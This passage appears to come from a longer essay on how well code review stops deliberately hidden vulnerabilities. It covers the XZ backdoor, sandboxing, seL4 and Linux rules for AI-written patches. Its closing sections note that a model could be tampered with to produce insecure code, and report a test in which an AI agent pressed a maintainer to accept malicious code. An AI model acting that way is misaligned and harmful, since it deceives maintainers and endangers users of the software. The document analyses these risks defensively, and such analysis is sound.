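Counting only known attacks can make a weaker review process look much better than a stronger one. If reviewers stopped 60 percent of attacks but recognised only 5 percent of those as hostile, and half of the successful backdoors were later discovered, review would appear to have stopped 13 percent of known attacks. If reviewers stopped only 20 percent of attacks but recognised half of those as hostile, and just 5 percent of the successful backdoors were later discovered, review would appear to have stopped 71 percent.

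Discovered backdoors may also be unusually clumsy. PHP's contained a conspicuous word, and XZ's slowed a program that a performance specialist happened to be watching. A backdoor that ran faster or caused no memory errors would have been harder to find by accident. The five weeks that XZ's backdoor lasted are therefore weak evidence of how long a typical one lasts.

The known cases also support a more favourable view of review. The XZ attackers spent nearly 28 months making harmless contributions and complaining under invented names before they added the backdoor. If hidden vulnerabilities easily passed review, they could have emailed a few to maintainers until one got through. They may have chosen the slower approach because they thought a maintainer would reject a direct submission or remember who had sent it.

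Torvalds made a similar point in 2003 when he called it "telling" that the attacker had chosen the CVS copy over BitKeeper. But his argument was mainly about how developers stored the code. If someone had altered a public BitKeeper copy, its owner would have noticed at the next update, because the two versions would no longer have matched. The attacker may have chosen CVS just to avoid that check, without worrying about human reviewers. The PHP attacker had a working password, so did not need to persuade anyone.

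The XZ backdoor is better evidence that review deters attackers, though the people behind it had other reasons to want Jia Tan's position as a maintainer. A complete backdoor needs much more code than a small memory error, and is probably more reliable. Controlling the releases let them add a script that was not in the public history, and being a maintainer let them answer the bug reports. The selection problem also weakens this argument, because nobody would know about any attackers who submitted small flaws directly and succeeded.

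Jia Tan also seems to have been willing to risk ordinary review for small changes. The full stop in the Landlock check got past Collin, and the libarchive patch got past developers who had no reason to trust its author. Jia Tan could easily have passed off either as a mistake. Review may therefore discourage attackers from openly submitting a whole backdoor, but do much less to discourage them from submitting a small flaw they can explain away.

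## How scrutiny differs between kernel code and sandboxed applications

The stray full stop that Jia Tan added to XZ disabled one of the package's protections. An equally small flaw in a kernel can expose everything on the machine. Some developers therefore argue that projects should focus their review on the kernel and put much less effort into reviewing programs inside a sandbox, which enforces limits on what they can reach.

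The processor runs kernel code in a privileged mode with access to all memory and hardware. It runs ordinary programs in a restricted mode, where they have to go through the kernel to get files, network connections and extra memory. An attacker who takes over the kernel can read any program's data and switch off the checks that would normally prevent this. Taking over an ordinary program usually gives the attacker access to whatever its user can reach, which may be a lot. A sandbox removes most of that access. A sandboxed video player might be able to read the file it is playing and draw on the screen, but not open the user's documents.

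### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base is all the code that must be correct for a given security property to hold. This code is called "trusted" because the property depends on it, whether or not anyone has checked that it deserves that trust.

During the Pvote review, Mark Miller offered a simple test for whether a line of code belongs to the trusted computing base for a given security property. It does if an attacker who could change that line to anything could then break the property.

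Miller's test can place unexpected code in the trusted computing base. On Debian, XZ's compression library ran as part of OpenSSH, with the same powers, so it belonged to the trusted computing base for the property that only authorised people can log in. XZ's sandbox depended on the Landlock check that Jia Tan broke, so that check also belonged to a trusted computing base, for a different property.

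Linux is a monolithic kernel, so its drivers, file systems and networking all run in privileged mode. Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) point out in *The Jury Is In* that an attacker who compromises one of these services has compromised the whole system, so every application's trusted computing base includes all of them. They put the kernel at 26 million lines, which would contain about 13,000 bugs even at an optimistic rate of one per 2,000 lines.

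### The case for reviewing some code less

The argument for uneven review is about expected losses. Suppose a patch has a small probability *q* of containing a hidden vulnerability, reviewers have a catch rate of *p*, and a vulnerability that gets through does damage *D*. The expected loss from the patch is

*q* × (1 − *p*) × *D*.

An extra reviewer who raises the catch rate from 60 to 70 percent reduces expected damage by 0.1 × *q* × *D*, where *q* is the probability of a sabotage attempt and *D* is the damage from a flaw that gets through. If a kernel flaw does a hundred times as much damage as a flaw in a sandboxed program, that reviewer prevents a hundred times as much damage by working on the kernel. The gap could be wider, because saboteurs have more reason to attack the kernel, which raises *q*.

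This assumes that the sandbox always holds. Let *d* be the damage an attacker can do inside it, and *e* the chance that the attacker can also escape and do the full damage *D*. A flaw in the sandboxed program then costs, on average, about

*d* + *e* × *D*.

With *d* = 1 and *D* = 100, a 1 percent chance of escape doubles the expected damage to 2, and a 10 percent chance raises it to 11. The extra reviewer is then worth 50 times as much on the kernel as on the sandboxed program if the chance of escape is 1 percent, but only about nine times as much if it is 10 percent. Light review makes sense only if escapes are rare and the sandbox contains little of value.

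### Core code and drivers

This argument suggests that maintainers should read code more closely when it could do more damage. Some evidence that they do comes from the kernel's core, which manages memory, processor time and other basics on every machine. Torvalds said in 2003 that he would certainly read any emailed patch to a core file. Mistakes in the core also affect many users, so somebody is likely to notice those that cause visible trouble.

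Drivers differ from core kernel code because each one matters only to people with a particular device. The company that makes the device may employ most of the people who understand the driver, and a reviewer without the hardware can't easily run the code. But on a machine that loads the driver, a flaw in it can do as much damage as a flaw in the core.

CVE-2015-4001, one of the flaws Biggs and colleagues examined, was in a driver for connecting a wireless accessory. A subtraction could give a negative result, which the next step treated as a very large amount of data to copy into memory. An attacker could send a crafted network packet to crash the kernel, or possibly to run their own code with the kernel's privileges. The driver was in Linux's "staging" area, which holds code that does not yet meet the project's usual standards, but on a machine that used it, it ran with the same privileges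 as the core kernel.

Counting Reviewed-by tags is a poor way to compare how closely people read different parts of the kernel. The tag is optional, so reviewers in subsystems with more tags per patch may just be stricter about recording their reviews.

Error rates are indirect evidence of how closely people review code. In 2001 Andy Chou and colleagues at Stanford reported that some kinds of error were up to seven times as common in Linux drivers as in the rest of the kernel. When Nicolas Palix and colleagues repeated the work on versions released between 2003 and 2010, drivers still contained the most faults in total, but their rate per line had fallen below that of file systems and of the code for particular processors. Error rates also depend on testing and on how difficult the code is, so people were not necessarily reviewing drivers more closely than file systems. But the change weakens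 the view that drivers are the neglected part of the kernel.

### WireGuard's first version for FreeBSD

In 2021, developers found that a very poor implementation of WireGuard, a protocol for encrypted network tunnels, had entered the FreeBSD kernel after public review and was about two weeks from release. The code warranted unusually careful review because it was written in C, ran in the kernel, handled data from the internet and did its own cryptography.

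Netgate, a company that sells firewalls based on FreeBSD, paid the developer Matt Macy to write a WireGuard implementation for the FreeBSD kernel. *WireGuard bounces off FreeBSD—for now* (Edge, 2021) reports that Netgate pointed to a public review that had opened in August 2020. The code was merged, and Macy moved on. In March 2021, the FreeBSD developer Kyle Evans wrote to the WireGuard mailing list about supporting the code. He then spent a week rewriting it with Jason Donenfeld, WireGuard's creator, and Matt Dunwoodie, who had worked on the OpenBSD version.

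Donenfeld (2021), in *WireGuard for FreeBSD in development for 13.y*, reported that FreeBSD's WireGuard code had arbitrary delays to cover up race conditions, checks that approved everything, missing parts of the protocol, ways to crash the kernel, and "catastrophic cryptographic vulnerabilities".

Evans thought some of this was exaggerated, but even by his account the first review had missed serious faults. In his reply to Donenfeld, he confirmed the delays and the crashes, but remembered only one security bypass and one buffer overflow, and found only one check that always approved its input. He did not see how anyone could use the overflow to run code remotely, though he thought a skilled local user could use it to gain privileges. He said he was not qualified to judge the claims about cryptography.

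A shortage of suitable reviewers, even for code this important, seems to explain much of this. Macy wrote that he was not sure who in the FreeBSD community had both the cryptographic background and the energy to review the code. Donenfeld had the background, but he and Macy had not managed to work together. Donenfeld said his messages and reviews had gone unanswered, while Macy said Donenfeld would review the code only if they worked through it together.

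The faults had also reached some users already. ServeTheHome's *pfSense and FreeBSD Pull Back on Kernel WireGuard Support* describes WireGuard as one of the biggest new features of pfSense 2.5, the firewall software Netgate had just released.

Besides their expertise, the second group of readers had the advantage of knowing the code was probably bad and having a trustworthy version to compare it with. At one stage they rearranged the code's functions to match the order in the OpenBSD version, so they could see the two side by side. Reviewers of a new kernel patch rarely have anything like this. The group also replaced about 40,000 lines of cryptographic code with a single file of 1,800 lines, so the next reviewer would have much less to check.

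Evans still removed the driver before the release. He said that three developers "working and beating on it" was not a high enough bar for a driver with such severe security implications. Netgate's *Painful lessons learned in security and community* similarly says of the original work that even the best developers need reviews and that a first review may miss a bug. Netgate objected strongly to the way Donenfeld had publicised the faults. Development continued outside the main system, and by 2024 FreeBSD was patching the driver in its release versions.

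Nobody has suggested that Macy planted any of the faults. Several were obvious to a reader who knew the protocol, so reviewers would probably have been even less likely to notice a disguised flaw in the same code.

### What application developers look for

Application developers often give security little attention too, whether or not their code runs in a sandbox. For *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed 182 code reviewers without first telling them that the study was about security. When asked what they focused on, only nine mentioned security, while 23 mentioned performance. After the survey mentioned vulnerabilities, 111 said they always considered security.

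The first answer is probably closer to what the developers do. Nine is likely too low, because people may forget to list something they check out of habit. But few developers will want to say they ignore vulnerabilities once a survey has asked about them. In the team's earlier experiments, many reviewers overlooked flaws until somebody mentioned security, which also suggests that the 111 overstated how much attention they pay to it.

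Braz and Bacchelli also interviewed ten developers, and seven of them assumed that another team or part of the system would handle security. One, who worked mainly on the user interface, thought security was more a matter for the people handling the data. Another, who worked on data handling, did not feel able to check the interface. Two said they gave security less attention because their code was internal, and one of them described thinking about it "for like 3 seconds".

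These developers were informally making the argument for light review. Their assumption is sound if another component does limit the damage, but they gave little sign of having checked that it does. Only 12 percent of the survey respondents said security experts reviewed their changes. Data that crosses a boundary goes unchecked if the reviewers on each side assume the other side checks it.

The survey respondents were volunteers recruited through online forums and the researchers' own contacts, so the percentages may not apply to developers in general. Very few respondents worked on embedded devices, and the results provide little evidence about kernel maintainers.

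### Chromium's "Rule of 2"

Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, requires developers to consider what privilege code will run with before they add it. Its guideline, *The Rule Of 2*, allows code to have at most two of three risky features: handling untrustworthy input, being written in a language such as C or C++ that does not prevent memory errors, and running with high privilege. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates the guideline to 2019.

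A browser can hardly avoid untrustworthy input, so developers usually have to choose a safer language or a sandbox. The PNG image format, for example, is complicated, and a malicious image could exploit a memory error in the code that decodes it. Chromium's developers recommend decoding PNGs in a sandboxed process, which then passes a plain grid of pixels to a more privileged one. An attacker who takes over the decoder still has to exploit the much simpler code that reads the grid.

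Chromium's security team will generally refuse a change that handles untrusted data, is written in an unsafe language such as C, and runs with high privilege. A reviewer can enforce this rule without finding a vulnerability, and a saboteur would struggle to get around it with a false explanation, because reviewers can see which language the code is written in and which process it runs in. Most of Linux's networking code has all three features, so under the same rule reviewers would have to refuse it, and they would also have refused the FreeBSD driver.

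Malwarebytes' *Google to support the use of Rust in Chromium* summarises Google's case that a safe language reduces the need for both sandboxes and security reviews, which speeds up development. This is reasonable for accidental memory errors. In March 2019, only about five of Chromium's 130 public critical bugs were not obviously caused by memory corruption. But a saboteur can write a false calculation or leave out a permission check in any language, so the proportion of memory errors among deliberate flaws could be quite different.

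Chromium's developers acknowledge that some existing code breaks the rule. For example, the process that handles networking on Windows is written in C++ and has no sandbox by default.

Sandboxed applications still need careful review, because somebody has to check the messages that cross the sandbox boundary. A guide for Chromium reviewers tells them to work out which side of each exchange is trustworthy and to assume that an attacker controls the other. The guide describes a request that would let a web page's process create a file anywhere on the machine as "definitely not OK". If the security of a change is unclear, it encourages reviewers to withhold approval until somebody has settled the question.

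When browser developers review code, they normally imagine that an attacker has taken over a process. This brings some of the suspicion of the Pvote review into everyday work without the social difficulty of believing that a friendly colleague is lying.

### Escapes

Attackers sometimes escape the sandbox. In March 2025 Google fixed CVE-2025-2783, a flaw in the system that Chrome's processes use to exchange messages on Windows. The security company Kaspersky had found attackers using it against organisations in Russia, including news outlets and universities. Victims only had to click a link. Kaspersky traced the flaw to a logical error in how Chrome's sandbox interacts with Windows, and Mozilla then found a similar flaw in Firefox. In July 2025 Google fixed CVE-2025-6558, a flaw in Chrome's graphics code that attackers were already using to escape the sandbox.

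The March flaw is a useful warning because it was a logical error, which the Rule of 2 is not meant to prevent. The two cases cannot be used to estimate *e*, the chance of escape, because investigators know only about the escapes that somebody detected. Working escapes are difficult to find and expensive to buy, so most criminals probably don't have one. A government might have one, and could also more easily fund a long campaign like the one against XZ.

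Code can also escape a sandbox through the kernel. The design document for Chromium's Windows sandbox, in a copy published by the Chromium-based browser Thorium, describes a privileged "broker" process that controls one or more restricted "target" processes without a special kernel driver. Windows itself therefore has to enforce the restrictions. By Miller's test, the operating system's kernel belongs to the trusted computing base of every sandbox that runs on it, which strengthens the case for reviewing kernel code closely.

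### Damage inside the sandbox

Even a perfect sandbox leaves a program with the access it needs for its job. Chromium's *Compromised renderers* explains that an attacker who takes over the process displaying one website should not be able to read or change another site's stored data. But the process displaying a bank's website has to handle that bank's pages, so an attacker who controls it can read the customer's balance without escaping the sandbox.

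Sandboxing would not have prevented the flaws in earlier experiments either. The program that paid employees for requesting a negative number of holidays would have done so in any sandbox, because its purpose was to handle those requests. A sandboxed copy of Hack-a-Vote could still have altered votes. The voting program is part of the trusted computing base for counting votes correctly, however little else it can access.

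Whether a program is sandboxed is therefore a poor guide to how much review it needs. A sandboxed game with no personal data needs little, but a sandboxed password manager may need as much as a driver, because an attacker could use the data it legitimately holds to get into everything else its user owns. Its developers can at least keep the sensitive part small and separate from the code that draws menus or checks for updates, so that fewer lines pass Miller's test.

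### Machine checking in place of trust

Linux can also run less trusted code inside the kernel itself. eBPF lets people load small programs into a running kernel, for example to filter network traffic or measure performance. These programs would normally become part of everyone's trusted computing base. To limit what they can do, the kernel's verifier checks each program before it runs.

The verifier works through the paths a program could take and tracks the values each variable might hold. Suppose a program reads item *i* from a table of 64 items, numbered from 0 to 63. If the program first tests *i* and stops when it is out of range, the verifier can prove that the read is safe. Without that test, the verifier rejects the program, even if the author knows that *i* will never be too large. It also rejects programs that it cannot prove will finish.

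The author's reputation and explanations don't affect the verifier's result. However, authors sometimes have to rewrite safe programs because the verifier can't prove that they are safe.

This protection depends on the verifier being correct. At the hacking contest Pwn2Own in March 2020, Manfred Paul used a mistake in the verifier, CVE-2020-8835, to go from an ordinary user account to full control of an Ubuntu machine. The verifier had calculated too narrow a range for some values, so it accepted out-of-bounds reads and writes. The mistake came from a patch meant to make those ranges more precise. It had passed ordinary review, and the stable team had copied it into the 5.4 series. Kernel developers have since changed the default settings so that ordinary users cannot load eBPF programs.

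The verifier mainly checks that a program uses memory safely and finishes. It can't determine whether a network filter is blocking the right traffic. A human still has to read the program to check that, but doesn't also have to search for memory errors.

### How much a smaller kernel would contain

A more drastic approach is to move most of the operating system out of privileged mode. A microkernel keeps only basic mechanisms in that mode, such as separating programs and passing messages between them. File systems, networking and drivers run as separate restricted processes, each with only the access it needs. Under this design, the wireless driver behind CVE-2015-4001 could have exchanged messages with the Wi-Fi service and the applications using it, but could not have overwritten kernel memory.

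To estimate the benefit, Biggs and colleagues took all 115 Linux vulnerabilities rated critical as of late 2017 and asked what each would have done in a hypothetical microkernel system with the same features. They judged the effect on one important application that needed a network connection, file storage and a display. Two of them classified each flaw independently, and the third settled disagreements.

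| Effect of the different design | Share of the 115 flaws |
|---|---|
| Eliminated by moving services out of the kernel | 29% |
| Also eliminated if the microkernel is formally verified | 11% |
| Reduced to less than critical | 56% |
| Still critical | 4% |

The 56 percent in the third row, found by subtracting the other figures, covers flaws that could still cause harm. For example, an attacker who took over the networking service could still cut an application's connection, even if the application encrypted and signed its data to keep it secret and detect changes.

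The estimate assumes that the application has no bugs and protects itself against every service it uses. Biggs and colleagues accept that most existing applications lack this protection, because there is little point in adding it on Linux. They also had an interest in the result, since Heiser leads the group that created seL4, the verified microkernel in their comparison. The flaws they studied were presumably accidental. A saboteur targeting a microkernel system might try to get code into the service that mattered most to the victim, so the microkernel could limit the damage from a smaller share of deliberate flaws.

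In *Microkernels really do improve security* (2018), a post on his blog microkerneldude, Heiser called the monolithic design "fundamentally and irreparably broken" for security. That goes further than the study, which compared real Linux flaws with a system nobody had built. Splitting up services also slows them down, because each request to a service needs extra switches between programs. Biggs and colleagues put the delay at a fraction of a microsecond per round trip, which they consider tiny compared with the work most services do. The effort of moving decades of Linux software to a new design would be much harder to dismiss.

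### A kernel with a proof

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) describes a kernel of about 10,000 to 12,000 lines with a proof that its C code matches its specification. Further proofs show that the specification can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability, and that the compiled program behaves as the C code does, so users do not have to trust the compiler.

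The seL4 proof changes the result of Miller's test for the code it covers. If an attacker altered a line so that the kernel no longer met its specification, the proof would fail, however innocent the change looked. The faulty line in CVE-2019-12819 went unnoticed for years because no reader connected it with distant code. The seL4 proof can't be completed until it accounts for all such connections.

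Verification still leaves some things to human judgement. The proof assumes that the hardware, the boot code and a small amount of low-level code are correct. It covers only a kernel running on a single core, and it does not rule out leaks through the timing of operations. The version that supports mixing critical and less critical real-time tasks is not yet verified, and Heiser expects that work to finish in 2027. A saboteur could also try to weaken the specification, so changes to it need the closest reading.

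Applying the same method to Linux is far out of reach. The first proof took 11 person-years for about 8,500 lines of C, and according to Heiser the effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. If size in lines is a fair substitute, 26 million lines is about 3,059 times as much code, and verifying it as one piece would take

11 × 3,059² ≈ 103 million person-years.

Dividing the code into 3,059 independent pieces would cut this to about 34,000 person-years, but Linux's parts are far from independent. Although the calculation is crude, even 34,000 person-years is impractical for a kernel that takes in more than 18,000 changes per release.

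Small, separate services are easier to check, even without a full proof. Heiser's group has built an operating system called LionsOS on top of seL4. Its driver for one Ethernet controller, written by a second-year student, has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 in the Linux driver for the same device. Early work suggests that automatic tools can verify components of this size, because seL4 isolates each one from the rest.

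Car makers and defence organisations use seL4, and hackers at a public event in 2021 failed to compromise a drone running it. But seL4's proof covers only the kernel. If someone hid a flaw in a voting program running on seL4, the kernel would protect the other programs on the machine, but the voting program could still miscount the votes.

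## Accepting patches written by AI

Few projects have a proof like seL4's, so in most projects a person still has to judge whether a change is safe. AI systems now write many of these changes. A patch is AI-written if an AI system produced all or most of its code, whoever submits it. Linux accepts AI-written patches if a human takes responsibility for them, while some other projects refuse them.

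### What Linux requires

The Linux kernel's current rules, set out in its documentation page *AI Coding Assistants*, forbid AI tools from adding a Signed-off-by line, because only a human can legally certify the right to submit code. The person who sends the patch must review everything the AI wrote, make sure it complies with the kernel's licence, add their own Signed-off-by line and take full responsibility for the patch.

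The document also gives a procedure for AI tools that look for bugs. A tool should try to build a small test that triggers the bug, write a fix, and check that the fix works. It must never send anything itself. It must also report anything it could not build or test, since maintainers already waste too much time on unverified reports.

According to the Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, contributors should also disclose which tools they used, which parts of the patch were affected, and how they tested it. If a few short prompts produced most of the code, they should include the prompts. Spelling corrections and mechanical renaming are exempt. A maintainer may treat the patch like any other, ask for more testing, leave it until after the human-written ones, or refuse it. Contributors should not send a patch they cannot explain and defend, and maintainers may reject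 such a patch without reviewing it in detail.

For much of 2026 there was also a tag for this purpose, Assisted-by. An earlier version of the Linux kernel documentation had instructions for contributors to name the AI tool and the exact model. In July developers proposed shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", for large language model, the type of AI system that writes code. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated the proposal for comment. It described the model names as free advertising with little useful information. The shorter form was in the documentation by September. In October maintainers agreed to drop the tag, and by early November the instructions for it were gone.

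According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*, the guidelines on tool-generated content were to stay the same after the tag was dropped. Contributors should still describe substantial AI use in ordinary sentences in the patch's message, but nobody checks that they do, or that they read the code before signing it.

### The undisclosed patch of 2025

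The rules grew out of an argument about one patch. In June 2025 Sasha Levin, who helps maintain the stable kernels, gave a conference talk, reported by LWN, about using language models in kernel work. He mentioned a patch that had been accepted under his name for kernel version 6.15. An AI system had written all of it, including the message explaining the change. In *No disclosure for LLM-generated patch?*, a comment on the LWN report, lucaswerkmeister (2025) was "baffled" that Levin had not disclosed this when he submitted the patch.

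Readers then found that the patch had mistakenly removed the marker `__read_mostly`, and that its message did not mention the removal. The marker can speed up access to a piece of data by telling the compiler to store it with other data that the kernel reads often and seldom changes.

In *ReviewGPT*, nevets (2025), the maintainer who had accepted the patch, explained that he missed the change because he thought Levin had written the code, and Levin would not lightly have removed the marker without mentioning it. He had relied on what he knew of Levin's habits, as reviewers often do, but Levin had not written the code.

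Levin had missed it too. Commenting as sashal (2025) in *No disclosure for LLM-generated patch?*, he said he had felt comfortable sending the patch because he had written `hashtable.h`, the kernel code it relied on. He accepted that the lost marker was an issue but thought readers were making too much of it. He also asked why AI tools needed a tag when developers had been sending patches generated by simpler tools for over a decade.

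Removing the marker did little damage. A Tom's Hardware report reposted by SoylentNews calls the removal a performance regression, but the maintainer thought the marker could probably go because the data was used only for trace output, where speed is not critical. His main objection was that the removal should have been a separate patch.

According to the same report, Torvalds admitted that the patch was not properly reviewed, partly because nobody had labelled it as AI-generated. A label might have made the maintainer read more carefully. But Levin knew that an AI had written the code and knew the subject better than almost anyone, and still did not notice a missing word in the changed lines.

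Corbet (2025) traces that summer's wider debate about AI tools in the kernel to the report of Levin's talk. In July, Gilbert (2025), in *[RFC PATCH] docs*, proposed that contributors use the patch's message to disclose automatically generated code. Konstantin Ryabitsev replied that the kernel already accepted a lot of generated material, such as automatically formatted code, without requiring disclosure. Maintainers discussed the question at their annual meeting in Tokyo, and the first rules followed in early 2026.

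### Why maintainers gave up on the tag

Too few people used the tag for disclosing AI help. LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) cites LWN's count that about 10 percent of changes in the 7.3 cycle, up to its seventh test version, had the tag (1,884 of 18,533). Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed that roughly 90 percent of contributors now use language models.

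Airlie's guess was about people, and using a model can mean much less than having it write the patch. But suppose that AI tools did help with 90 percent of the changes. That would be about 16,680 changes, of which 14,796 had no tag. The chance that an untagged change involved AI would then be

14,796 / 16,649 = 0.89, or 89 percent.

A maintainer could infer almost nothing from a missing tag. Some contributors had never heard of the rule, and others left the tag out because they feared a backlash. At least one maintainer was removing the tags before accepting patches.

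Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, opposed dropping the requirement without a replacement. He argued that a rule makes the project's expectations clear, and is worth having even if some people break it. He also feared that submitters would now push back when a maintainer asked about AI use. Torvalds replied that the project should expect people to understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use. He said the logic of a rule against AI would also require developers to give up compilers.

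Pinchart has a point about honest contributors, who mostly follow rules they know about. But neither position offers much protection against sabotage. Someone hiding a vulnerability would leave the tag off. They could also learn the code very well, as Jia Tan did with XZ, and pass any test of understanding.

### Projects that refuse AI-written code

In April 2024 Gentoo, a Linux distribution, banned contributions made with the help of AI language tools. Its council cited copyright, quality and ethical concerns such as the energy that AI systems use. A month later NetBSD, an operating system related to FreeBSD, declared that it would presume AI-generated code to be "tainted" and bar it without written approval from the project's core team. In 2025 QEMU, which lets one computer imitate another, announced it would decline contributions believed to contain AI-generated code.

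QEMU banned patches written by AI mainly because of licensing. Contributors must sign the Developer Certificate of Origin, which states that they have the right to submit their code. QEMU's developers doubted that anyone could honestly sign it for code from a model trained on other people's work. Linux uses the same certificate but leaves that judgement to the person signing.

Some projects are stricter than Linux. iXBT's *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026) reports that the computer maker System76 has banned AI content from COSMIC, its desktop software. It also says NetBSD, whose ban still stood in October 2026, had raised $120,000 in donations against a goal of $50,000. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) says most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI contributions, but it gives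 no count.

A shortage of reviewers is another reason to refuse AI-written patches. Producing a patch now takes little effort, but maintainers still need as much effort as before to read it. Node.js and OCaml have each received AI-generated patches of more than 10,000 lines, according to the report on SoylentNews, and the drawing tool tldraw began automatically closing all proposals from outsiders. Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026) adds that curl stopped paying rewards for bug reports because of AI-generated junk. After a bad experience of its own, the graphics library Mesa took a middle course, accepting generated code from people who understand what they submit.

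The case for accepting AI-written patches is that many of them are useful. *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) reported that AI fixes made up much of the second test version of Linux 7.4, which consisted mostly of one- and two-line changes. In the part of the kernel that runs eBPF programs, AI-written fixes had begun to outnumber AI-written bug reports.

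Torvalds had also begun using an AI assistant on the kernel. When somebody reported a bug in code he found too obscure to follow, he used AI tools to understand it. A test confirmed the bug and revealed three more, all from 2013. Refusing such help would have left those flaws in place for longer. The case is also somewhat at odds with his own standard, because he understood the code only with the tool's help.

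A ban on AI-written patches protects against hidden vulnerabilities mostly by saving maintainers time. If honest contributors obey it, maintainers have fewer patches to read and can read each one more carefully. A saboteur would ignore the ban, and maintainers would probably not notice if the code looked ordinary. A ban therefore makes more sense for a small project with one overworked maintainer, as XZ was, than for one that can find more reviewers. It also harms security if it turns away people who would have fixed old flaws.

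### More patches than reviewers can read

Human review works only if there are enough reviewers for the patches. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when AI raises the number of patches. The study followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to double their output with AI within a year. The measure of output was the number of merged pull requests, which are patches that developers submit through a site such as GitHub.

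The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then AI had written about 90 percent of the pull requests.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

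Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. He and colleagues attribute only part of this to AI, whose effect they estimate at 1.46 times in their main analysis. The total increase mattered more to reviewers than its cause. The company had also grown, so it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, and the load on each reviewer doubled.

The number of pull requests understates the increase in reading, because the median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. If the average size grew in the same proportion, reviewers had about 5.4 times as many lines to read in total, or 3.6 times as many per reviewer.

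Percentages also understate the growth in unreviewed code, because the total number of pull requests rose too. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. The number with no human review rose from 11 to 99, or 32 percent of the new total, which is about nine times as many. The number with human comments rose from about 39 to 65, while the number without any rose from 61 to 245.

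A typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. Reviewers with twice the load are unlikely to have read everything as closely as before, though some of these approvals surely followed careful reading, since good code may need no comment.

None of this produced an obvious drop in quality. The merge rate fell by six percentage points, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones stayed flat or fell slightly. In the two weeks after one of their AI-written changes was merged, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden decline, but warn that these measures miss many defects and outages.

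Reverts are especially weak evidence about hidden vulnerabilities, because developers undo a change when it causes visible trouble, which a saboteur would try to avoid. Even accidental bugs often take longer to surface than the study had time to observe. In Qu's kernel data, half the bugs survived for more than about eight months. At this company, the share of AI-written code rose most steeply only after November 2025, five months before the data ended.

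The company was also unusual in that it paid for unlimited AI use and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest. In repositories created before 2022, the gain was small and not statistically significant. The Linux kernel is much older, but the number of commits per release has still grown. In May 2026 Torvalds said the last two releases had contained about 20 percent more commits than earlier ones and linked the increase to AI tools, according to OpenNET's *Благодаря AI для включения в ядро Linux стали присылать на 20% больше*. At the October meeting, Kroah-Hartman told maintainers to expect a "firehose" of patches and bug reports for about 18 months.

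### An author with nothing to lose

Maintainers also rely on contributors having a reputation to lose. An AI system has none, so writing a bad patch does not hurt its standing with maintainers as it would a human contributor's.

The kernel project handles this by putting a human's reputation behind every patch, which works best when that person is already well known. In July 2026, LWN's *Two LLM-assisted memory-management patch sets* contrasted the many AI-assisted patches from unknown developers with two large sets from respected ones, which were received very differently. Maintainers had good reason to treat them differently, since an established developer is more likely to have checked the code. But Levin was also an established developer, and the missing marker got through because the maintainer trusted him.

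Before AI, a saboteur without a reputation had to spend time writing useful patches to gain trust, as Jia Tan did. If AI can write those patches, a long list of accepted contributions becomes weaker evidence of skill, effort or good faith.

Correcting AI-written patches may also do less to train future colleagues, which is much of the benefit of correcting a newcomer's work. When Thomas Gleixner half-joked at the October meeting that the kernel needed a "Not-assisted-by" tag, Arnd Bergmann said he would find it useful for deciding whom to spend time helping. Torvalds suggested giving low priority to patches from people who know neither the kernel nor how to use the tools, and making it harder for newcomers to contribute. That would slow down a saboteur, but it would also turn away some people who might have become reviewers.

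### Whose mistake was it?

Sabotage is even harder to tell from an honest mistake when an AI wrote the patch. The same flawed code could come from an ordinary error by the model, a user who asked for the flaw, or someone who tampered with the model so that it produces insecure code.

Questioning the submitter also helps reviewers less when an AI wrote the patch. Honest submitters can usually explain why a line is there if they wrote it themselves, but they may have no idea if a model wrote it. A saboteur can therefore blame the AI for a suspicious line, which is an even easier excuse than claiming to have made a mistake.

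The earlier example gives a sense of what this could cost. With three attempts against a reviewer who had a 60 percent catch rate, the attacker succeeded 56 percent of the time if maintainers recognised half of the caught patches as hostile. Suppose the new excuse cuts recognition to one in ten. After each failure, the attacker is then free to continue with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so the chance of success is

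0.4 × (1 + 0.54 + 0.54²) = 0.73, or 73 percent.

The reviewer is no worse at finding flaws in this example. The attacker gains only because being caught has fewer consequences.

A reader commenting on LWN argued that AI errors also differ from those of a well-meaning human, so reviewers are not looking for them. The commenter's example was a polished, well-documented patch that calls functions the model has made up. This mistake would do little harm in the kernel, because the code would not build. A more worrying problem is that clear explanations and tidy code used to suggest that the author had taken care, but a model can produce both for a patch that is wrong.

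An AI agent, a system that acts on its own, can also argue for its patch. In tests the UK AI Security Institute ran from 25 to 28 July 2026, an agent pressed a real maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

This is encouraging, particularly since none of the known attacks on Linux, PHP and XZ failed because a reviewer rejected the code. But a single refusal is statistically compatible with a catch rate anywhere from about 3 to 100 percent. The pressure also resembles the complaints that wore down XZ's maintainer. An agent can write such messages as often as its instructions or its own course of action require, and a maintainer has to read each one.

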